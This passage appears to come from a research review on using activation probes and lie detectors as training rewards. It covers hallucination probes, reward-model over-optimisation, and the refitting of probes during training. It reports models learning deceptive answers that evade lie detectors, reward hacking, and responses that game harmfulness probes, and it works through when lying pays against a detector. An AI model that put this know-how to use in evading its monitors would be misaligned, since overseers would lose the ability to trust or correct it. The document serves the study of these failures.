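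| The same, choosing from 32 responses | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The untrained model with monitoring already achieved 31%. With one response per claim, training added about 26 points, so less than half of the headline figure comes from reinforcement learning. Without the probes, the trained model would achieve only the 10%.

That 10% is interesting because the reward applied to the responses and not to the original answers. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not achieve the 10% by saying less. Inserting responses reduced the number of claims to about 59, a much smaller drop than the one in hallucinations.

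Other abilities changed little. Most benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original, and the largest loss was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But inserting responses disrupted about 3% of answers. In one, the model incorrectly wrote that it knew of no case called *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, and then kept retracting what it wrote about the case.

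### Cost compared with a judge that searches

Gemini could have graded the responses during training instead of the probes. At $35 per thousand searches, the first 300 steps would have cost

32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064

The researchers spent about $3,818 computing the probe-based rewards for those steps, roughly 90 times less. In a blog post, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of all 360 steps at about $2,500, without explaining the difference.

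Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Gemini graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions as examples for the two reward probes, and at the same price per search this would cost about $23,000. Including it reduces the cost advantage to about 13 times for a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes. The labels for the two monitoring probes cost extra, but a system with Gemini as its judge would also need some way to find hallucinations.

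Asking Gemma to grade its own responses would also take little compute, but it worked less well. The researchers drew 256 responses per claim from the untrained model and selected one. The selected response succeeded 34% of the time when the probe scores helped choose it, and 22% when Gemma's own grades replaced those scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about response quality that was missing from its written grades.

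### Testing the probes on the trained model

Training could still have made the probes unreliable on the trained model. Developers who want to keep using the probes need to know whether this has happened, because otherwise they would have to keep running the frozen copy alongside the trained model.

Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 responses from the trained model for each flagged claim. They chose by majority vote whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then used the matching reward probe to pick the best response of that kind. They did this once with the trained model's activations and once with the base model's. The table shows what happened to the hallucinations that the monitor caught, averaged over three training runs.

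| How the system chose a response | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the only one | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Best of 32, trained model's activations | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |
| Best of 32, base model's activations | 22.7% | 32.7% | 55.5% |

The source of the activations made almost no difference, so the reward probes ranked responses about equally well on both models. But this is a weak test, because choosing from 32 responses raised the total by only three points over using a single response, and part of that gain may come from the vote, which doesn't use the probes. A probe that had become useless on the trained model might therefore have lowered the total by only a few points. The paper does not report a comparison with picking at random among the responses that won the vote, which would have shown how much the probes contributed.

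The monitoring probes also kept working after training. On the trained model, 88% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations (precision), and they caught 61% of all hallucinations (recall). With responses inserted into the answer, precision was 85% and recall 56%. Recall on the untrained model, with responses kept out of the answer, had been 62%. Since the threshold stayed at 0.7 throughout, the scores can't have drifted far. However, the reward never depended on these two probes' scores for the model's responses, so the model had little to gain from evading them. Training put direct pressure only on the correction and retraction probes, and the evidence for those comes from the ranking test, which is weaker.

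A ranking test can also miss a shift in the scores. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to a base model to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then applied it to versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning that did not use the probe. In six runs on harder problems, the probe's AUC was still between 0.895 and 0.953. But in ten runs on easier problems, the average score for problems without a derivable answer had risen to between +2 and +13, although a positive score was supposed to mean that the answer was derivable. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, so the probe could still separate the two groups, but not with the original threshold of zero.

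Probes in other projects have survived reinforcement learning too. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the AUC of a safety probe fitted on a frozen image generator fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 on the trained generator. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to discourage a language model from writing out reasoning after it had already settled on an answer. The unchanged probe had an AUC of 1.000 on programming problems before, during and after training. That is good evidence against evasion on those problems, but the perfect scores suggest that reasoning written before the model settled on an answer was unusually easy to tell apart from reasoning written afterward.

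Gemma may not have changed enough to disrupt its probes. After training, the average KL divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities was 0.013 to 0.019 per token on factual claims. A longer run, or one that required a larger change in behaviour, would be a harder test of the probes.

### Was behaviour easier to change than representations?

Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations, the way its activations encode information, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Changing representations alone earned no reward here, so the model could realistically earn more only by writing better responses or text that the probes scored wrongly. Gemini's grades suggest that better responses were easier to find than misleading ones, at least within 360 steps.

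The study also can't show that the frozen copy was responsible. A direct test would repeat the training with the same probes on live activations, still without a gradient through the probes, but the paper and its appendices don't include such a run. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness probe kept its AUC when its score was used only as a reward, so much of the protection may have come from avoiding the gradient.

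In The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the work, *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that when training went on too long, the model became incoherent before the probes' signal failed. He also said that the method worked better than he had expected. The paper acknowledges that further optimisation might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

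The evaluation also has a weakness, because Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If Gemini is too lenient towards some kind of response, the probes can learn that leniency, the model can exploit it, and the final grades will not reveal it. McGrath thinks it implausible that the model learned to anticipate what a stronger model with web search would find. That is a good argument against elaborate deception, but the model could exploit a shared bias without such foresight. Some corrections that Gemini counted as fixes replaced an invented detail with a safe generality. In one, a made-up crash on a particular highway became a general remark about the causes of blood loss. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but did not report in the paper how often they agreed with Gemini.

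Hallucination is also only one task, and scores based on activations do not always make good rewards. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features of a robot-control model that were found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts. Choosing actions by these features produced much higher internal scores than choosing at random but did not make the robot more successful. The model's weights never changed, so the problem was the score itself. Goodfire's probes had the advantage of learning from hundreds of thousands of graded responses.

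Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, because the company helps other companies adapt their models. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says these deals start at seven figures. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion around the time of the study, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* later reported takeover interest at a much higher price. Balsam points out that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so it would lose business if training ruined its probes. He and McGrath advise against using the method on frontier models for now, and Balsam would not currently use it to make a model less deceptive.

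The most important limitation may be that Gemma had little incentive to hide its hallucinations. Admitting a mistake didn't lower its reward, and no other part of the reward favoured confident falsehoods. In the interview, Balsam suggested adding a competing incentive, and McGrath agreed that this would be a good experiment, noting that human raters like confident answers and can't always check them. With such an incentive, Gemma could earn more reward by misleading the probes than by being accurate. In other experiments, models did evade lie detectors that were run on a frozen copy.

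## How a model can still find outputs that a frozen detector misjudges

A probe on a frozen copy sends no gradient to the model, but training still rewards texts based on the probe's score. If the model happens to write a lie that the probe scores as honest, the policy gradient makes that lie more likely.

### How training finds a detector's mistakes

Suppose a model answers a question truthfully 90% of the time. In another 9.9% of cases it tells a lie that the detector catches, and in the last 0.1% it tells a lie that the detector misses. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, a caught lie −1 and a missed lie 2, so the average reward is about 0.8.

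Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how policy-gradient training moves probability between outputs in a simplified model. In the simplest case, the logit of an output y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. In the example, the logit of the truth at first grows about 150 times as fast as that of the missed lie, because the truth is so much more common. But once the model almost always tells the truth, r̄ is close to 1 and the truth gains almost nothing further. The missed lie still earns 1 more than the average, so it keeps growing, slowly at first and then faster as it becomes more common.

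Real training can reinforce the missed lie only after sampling it. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of drawing it at least once is 0.8% at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that if a scorer misjudges only sufficiently improbable outputs, its errors hardly change the result of a run of fixed length. However, the maximum probability these outputs can have under their bound shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy.

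A KL penalty limits how far this process can go. With penalty weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference policy. If the reference is the starting model from the example, the best policy tells the missed lie about 14% of the time at β = 0.2 and about 96% of the time at β = 0.1. A modest change in the penalty can therefore separate a mostly honest model from a mostly dishonest one. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot training, uses the same formula to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify.

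### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the labels to train and test smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised answers against each fixed proxy and tracked the gold score.

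The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance.

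Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty, like stopping early, kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

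Later work has clarified how much better data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra optimisation can't raise this limit once K exceeds the logarithm. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 37%. In experiments over the same range, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting existing samples, so it may not carry over exactly to a policy in training.

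The true score does not always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against fixed reward models and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Reward models with more training data were harder to exploit. When they picked the best of 64 answers, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

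In the same experiments, policies learned the particular mistakes of their scorer. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts in response to 97% to 100% of questions about things that do not exist. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it failed to answer 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions, depending on the starting model. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

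Checking answers against a rubric, or written list of criteria, does not prevent over-optimisation. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. The training reward kept rising to 72%, but the true score had fallen by step 600.

### A lie detector used only for labelling

A detector can shape training even if it never scores the model's own answers. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) considered a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer lies they don't notice, while expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth. The developer can't afford expensive labels for every answer, so it uses a lie detector to choose which ones the expensive labellers review.

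The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each gives an assistant background facts and a question about them, followed by a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

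Cundy and Gleave's detector was a logistic regression on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the middle layer and last token. They fitted it and set its threshold on 5% of the data. Its AUC was 0.993. However, when set to catch more than 99% of lies, it wrongly flagged over 10% of truthful answers, so a developer who wants few false alarms has to let some lies through.

They used the detector to label another 90% of the data. A missed lie had a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. A simulated labeller then chose between the two answers in each conversation, picking the lie with probability

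e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

With these rewards, a lie that the detector misses beats the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives 12% for a lie that it catches, although the paper reports 5%.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices in two ways. The on-policy method, GRPO, first fits a reward model to the choices. The model being trained then generates eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The off-policy method, DPO, trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers, without generating new ones. Both methods started from a version of Llama fine-tuned on the winning answers.

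The detector took no further part in training, so a policy could learn about the detector's blind spots only through the labels or a reward model fitted to those labels.

### What decided between honesty and evasion

The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the finished policies' new answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three policies that they examined closely on 100 prompts.

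| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 0.7 to 0.75, and almost all of the deceptive answers evaded the detector used for labelling. The threshold is uncertain, since one comparison in the paper puts it near 0.6. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

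A more accurate reward model made the problem worse. When Cundy and Gleave trained one directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the detector needed a true positive rate above about 0.75 for GRPO to produce honest policies, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary reward model. The labels contained the detector's mistakes, so a more accurate reward model reproduced those mistakes more closely. More accurate proxies had helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because their labels came from the gold score itself.

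The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate of about 70%, penalty weights below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected lies, while stronger penalties brought deception towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 90%, the weight made much less difference. This is consistent with the finding that a KL penalty works like stopping early, because the reference model was mostly honest and anything that kept the policy close to it would have favoured honesty.

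Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO mainly to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that score well, whereas DPO trains on only one pair, which gives little information about which features of a lie helped it to win. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate exploration. Off-policy training isn't safe in general either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described it well.

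Model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors did improve slightly with size, from an AUC of 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model. But a larger reward model might also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

The detector was still somewhat useful after the policy learned to evade it. The policy trained with the 57% detector produced lies that scored just under the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

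One variant penalised every flagged answer without an expensive review, which would save about 48,600 reviews in a typical set-up. Most policies were honest when the detector's true positive rate was between 80% and 90%, but in early results deception increased again above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms, which now lowered the reward for truthful answers, gave the reward model extra information about how the detector worked.

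### Why lying paid above the break-even point

A simple calculation suggests that a much weaker detector should have been enough. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model can't tailor its lies to the detector, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, which is more than a lie gets on average once t exceeds 1/3. At t = 0.57, an average lie would get 0.29, yet the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers.

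The labelling method accounts for a little of this gap, since it moves the break-even point only slightly. The ordinary reward model learned only which answer won, not the rewards. An average lie wins with probability 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t, which drops below one half when t exceeds 0.38.

Selective lying can explain much more. The rate t is measured across the lies in the dataset, but a model needs only one kind of lie that the detector usually misses. Suppose one kind makes up a fifth of the dataset's lies, and the detector catches 10% of that kind and 85% of the rest. It then catches 70% overall, so a random lie earns −0.1, but a lie of the first kind earns 1.7. The break-even miss rate is still 1/3, but it now applies to the lies the model chooses to tell.

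By this reasoning, lying could increase reward at any t below 1, so selective lying could account for the whole gap. But selective lying doesn't explain why the policies became honest at a t of around 0.7 instead of 0.9. One likely reason is that missed lies become too rare to learn from. Among the 58,500 deceptive answers used for training, a detector with t = 0.6 misses about 23,400, while one with t = 0.95 misses about 2,900. The reward model trained directly on the rewards recognised about 70% of missed lies at t = 0.6 but only about 35% at t = 0.88.

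At t = 0.6, the reward model also correctly classified about 80% of caught lies. As a rough estimate, the detector had therefore missed at least 70% of the lies that the reward model classified as missed. A lie from this group would earn at least 1.1 on average, slightly more than the truth. GRPO can also search beyond the dataset for new lies that score even higher, which may be why policies trained with this reward model kept lying up to about t = 0.75.

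Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy is the whole explanation. Between t = 0.88 and t = 0.70, its recognition of missed lies rose from about 35% to 55%, but deception rose from about 25% to 90%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty may explain why a small change could have such a large effect. At β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, raising a lie's reward by 0.3 multiplies its odds by about 20.

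The simple calculation fits random checks better, because a model can't tailor its lies to avoid a random check. But random checks can cost more. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can afford 18,000 expensive labels. If the developer used them all on randomly chosen answers, a lie would earn an average reward of about 1.5, so lying would still be rewarded. With the same number of labels, the developer could train a detector that catches 80% of lies and review every answer it flags. A lie would then earn an average of −0.4, if the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.

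Random checks with the same expected penalty can produce different results depending on how often they occur. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers against the gold score and penalized those with too much unsupported reward. They kept the expected penalty the same by making penalties larger when checks were rarer. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to those from before reinforcement learning 71.4% of the time when training had checked 20% of answers, 67.2% when it had checked 2%, and 66.6% when it had checked none. The researchers attributed part of the difference to rare, very large penalties that dominated individual updates.

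Another setup checked only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. The policy then produced 3.7% more answers than expected just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% under random checks. This might be an early sign of evasion, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

### Probes as rewards for robots and arithmetic

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that choosing a robot's actions by internal features raised the score but not the success rate. It compared methods on only four simulated episodes, which are too few to measure the harm. The robot-control model, Octo-Base, succeeded in all four when left alone and in three with the experimenters' own method of sampling actions. It succeeded in one with the actions that scored highest on the features, no more than with random choices. In *CriticHack*, where training did change the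 robot's policy, learned visual rewards increased both successes and failures involving the wrong object, while the true reward increased only successes.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared several uses of the same probe in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to combine given numbers into a target number, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

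The results were very different when the reward was the probe's score, p. In the table, v is the program's verdict, and accuracy is measured on the model's first answer.

| Use of the probe | Reward | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reward, starting from a model already trained on v | p | 55.0% (before) | 23.6% |
| Only reward, starting from a model not yet trained on v | p | 29.0% (before) | 7.3% |
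| Multiplier | v × p | 58.3% (trained on v alone) | 61.1% |
| Baseline | v | – | Not tested |

With the probe as the only reward, its average score reached 0.99 while accuracy collapsed. The probe had learned to associate a structured style of reasoning with correct answers, so training could reward the style without the arithmetic. In the second run, every answer had at least three stylistic markers, compared with 15% of answers from the model trained on the program's verdict. No gradient passed through the probe. However, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy of the model that the probe read with the latest version each round, so changes in the activations may have contributed to the collapse.

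The probe could distort the reward much less when it was used as a multiplier on the checking program's score. The program gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer can never earn more than 0.1. Accuracy did not collapse in this run, but the gain of 2.8 points was not significant in the more conservative of two tests. The method also needs a program that can check answers, which developers rarely have for honesty.

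If the probe served as a baseline, training would subtract its average score on the other answers to the same prompt from the verified reward. The probe would then only reduce noise, and the policy would gain nothing by fooling it. This argument is sound in theory, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not compare the method with ordinary training. They found that a probe was about as accurate on a 1.5-billion-parameter model as on the smaller one, but they used the probe in training only with the smaller model and the same arithmetic game. Those runs are weak evidence about larger models or about honesty.

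A probe can work as the main reward in some settings. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The probe estimated whether an answer to a science question met each criterion in a rubric, and the weighted total served as the reward. Training raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote out its verdicts. Specific criteria may have made it harder for the policy to earn reward through style instead of content, but the over-optimisation in *Rubric Dropout* suggests that a longer run could still have over-optimised the reward.

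## Refitting the probe as the model changes

A fixed scorer has the same blind spots for the whole run, so the model can learn to exploit them over time. Developers can instead refit the scorer as the model changes, either by continuing from its last weights or by retraining it from scratch. Refitting makes some kinds of evasion ineffective, but it also changes what the model gains by altering its activations.

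### What each choice leaves open

Suppose harmful text has an average probe score of 2 and harmless text an average of −2, with the threshold at 0. Training then shifts all the model's activations so that every score drops by 4. If the developer leaves the probe frozen, harmful text now averages −2, below the threshold, and the hinge penalty max(0, 1 + z), where z is the score, falls from 3 to 0 for an average harmful token.

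If the developer refits the probe, the new threshold lies halfway between the new averages of −2 and −6. Harmful text is again 2 above the threshold, and the penalty returns to 3. A shift that affects harmful and harmless text equally therefore lowers the penalty only until the next refit. The model can still lower the penalty permanently by writing harmless text, or by making its activations on harmful and harmless text so similar that no probe of this kind can tell them apart.

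A probe that continues from its last weights may lag behind the model if it gets too few fitting steps between updates, and training can exploit the lag. Refitting from scratch removes the lag but takes more computation. For a linear probe with a hinge loss, the fitting problem is convex, so both methods should reach nearly the same solution if run long enough. With nonlinear probes, refitting from scratch may pick out different features each time, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to any one probe but spreads the training pressure over more of the activations.

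Moving only the threshold would take less work than refitting the probe, and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) suggests that it sometimes works. The paper tested frozen probes on models whose refusals had been weakened by fine-tuning on a few examples. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995 at the highest dose of fine-tuning, but in 49 of 72 cases their accuracy at the old threshold was at most 60%. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%. No one had trained these models against a probe, so a threshold can fail even without any pressure to evade the probe.

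### Three regimes for harmfulness probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen, continued and restarted probes on two language models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 had never learned to refuse, and the researchers had removed the refusal behavior from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels.

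In each of the 50 training updates, the current model answered 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, and the gradient of the hinge penalty passed through the probe at layer 19 into small adapters throughout the model. A KL penalty discouraged changes in the model's responses to ordinary instructions but did not cover the harmful prompts.

For each refit, the researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current model and fitted the probe to the new activations. They fitted a linear probe for 2,000 steps when it started from its previous weights and 5,000 when it started from scratch. They also tried a detector made of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activations, ReLU(Eh + e). The detector flagged a token if any of the 16 probes did.

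The table gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of answers to 40 new harmful prompts, as judged by another language model. For each run, the researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's benchmark performance, and chose the one that gave the least harmful answers on a different set of prompts.

| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continued | Restarted |
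|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting mattered far more than the type of probe. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the answers stayed largely harmful, and more complex probes did no better. It is unclear from the table whether continuing or restarting is better, since each did better once on Llama. Small differences also mean little with 40 prompts. The Llama checkpoint from the continued linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation on these prompts and 0.35 in another.

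The frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together, as in the simple example. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction, so changing only the threshold would not have been enough to follow the model.

### What the models wrote instead

The penalty favors answers that the probe scores as harmless, whether or not they are good answers. At the chosen checkpoints with continued probes, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some responses reinterpreted the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, such as a comment marking where the code for breaking into a network should go.

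Many responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. One promised a strategy for posting fake reviews but then just counted upwards from 1. So a harmfulness score near zero does not mean that the model learned to handle these requests well. The labelled answers never changed during training, so the refitted probes had no examples of broken text labelled undesirable. Responses to harmless requests were affected much less, and the trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

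The trained models remained less harmful under some attacks. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.59 for harmfulness, while the Llama model trained with 16 continued probes scored 0.07. Removing the directions linked to refusal raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with continued probes by at most 0.07, which is unsurprising because those models hardly ever refused explicitly. Models trained with restarted probes were less consistent, and three of the four scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

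Ordinary further training undid the gains. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 continued probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training may override the small adapters, but they did not test this. In any case, the models could still give harmful answers, and very little training brought that behavior back.

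The method worked more cleanly for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against probes for dishonesty at layers 20 to 35. They tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a continued linear probe and to 75% with several linear probes per layer, and the answers stayed coherent. However, the paper reports honesty results only for continued probes, so they don't show whether refitting was necessary.

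### A critic refitted on verified outcomes

Refitting a probe on old labelled answers can keep it up to date with changes in a model's activations, but not with new kinds of output. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* handles both changes, because a program can check every new answer. Its language model has 105 million parameters and turns random noise into text over 64 steps. The critic estimates the probability V(s) that an unfinished state s will lead to a correct final answer.

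The critic consists of a copy of the language model and a small head that turns the copy's activations into a score. The researchers first train both parts on the outcomes of the starting model's answers. Then they freeze the copy and repeat three steps:

1. For 32 prompts, the current model runs up to a random step between 8 and 40. The system differentiates the critic's score through one step of the model and updates the model's weights to raise that score.
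2. The updated model answers 32 new prompts in full, and the program checks the answers. The system stores each answer's state at step 40 together with the verdict, and keeps the newest 16,384 states.
3. The critic's head gets two fitting steps on stored states. Every tenth round, the system computes the critic's AUC on the newest 256 states and adds eight fitting steps if the AUC is below 0.9.

If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the main part of the critic's loss is

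−R log V(s) − (1 − R) log(1 − V(s))

which is lowest on average when V(s) equals the true probability of success. The model, by contrast, is trained to raise the logit, log(V/(1 − V)). The logit has no upper limit, so there is always more to gain, however confident the critic already is.

The researchers used Game24, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, to test training without the third step. After 250 rounds, the frozen critic's score on the training prompts averaged about 3 logits, or a 95% chance of success, but the true success rate was 78%. By round 1,500, the score had passed 80 logits, or near certainty, and the true success rate had fallen to 0%. Training the frozen critic on more examples beforehand did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers refitted the head, its scores stayed in a realistic range.

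The language model solved 44.0% of new puzzles before this training. The table shows the best and the final accuracy with different critics.

| Critic | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Head refitted, copy frozen | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Head and copy both refitted | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Neither refitted | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Head refitted, copy not trained on outcomes beforehand | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Head refitted, copy started from random weights | 37.9% | 4.1% |

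The frozen copy gave no protection by itself, because the gradient passed through it into the states it read. Refitting the head was also not enough if the copy's activations contained too little information about the outcome. Training the copy along with the head prevented a collapse but lost most of the improvement, perhaps because the model's target then moved too much between updates.

Another test shows how far a model can move before its critic needs refitting. The researchers computed the direction in which the initial critic's gradient would move the model's weights, then took a single step in that direction. On Game24, a step half as long as the distance the weights move in a whole training run raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but a step of the full distance lowered it by 1.2, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with other targets, the full step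 raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so the safe distance depends on the task.

The refitted critic was never fully up to date because its head was trained on states from both older and newer versions of the model. With 32 new states per round, the store covers the last 512 rounds, a third to a half of a run. The AUC check helps, but it tests only the ranking of states at step 40. Training relies on the slope of the score, which can be wrong even if the ranking is right. On sudoku puzzles, the critic's AUC stayed high while the model's accuracy peaked early and then declined.

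### Updating a scorer without true labels

The program's verdicts gave the critic new information about its mistakes. A scorer can also change during training without getting any such information, as happens when a model's own confidence is the reward. Zhao and colleagues measure confidence by self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51.

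The averaging helps explain why appending an already solved problem raised the fixed scorer's score, since easy text can offset low scores on a hard answer. If 200 tokens of real work average 15 and 200 tokens of padding average 25, the whole response scores 20. Training stayed stable when the current model supplied the score. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the reward came from the correct answers.

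It isn't clear why the live scorer resisted this trick, because padding would raise its average too. Perhaps the kinds of answers it scores highly keep changing, so the model can't adapt to a particular weakness for long. But the updates contain no information about which answers are correct, so the stability could be temporary, and later experiments suggest that it usually is.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. Training on these rewards initially matched training on correct answers, but nearly all settings eventually failed. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some rewards, including self-certainty, degraded gradually. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on up to 128 problems was stable, whereas training on 512 or more consistently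 led to reward hacking. The paper attributes the collapse to changes that affect many problems at once. Removing the shared component of these changes prevented the collapse, and adding it back made the collapse return.

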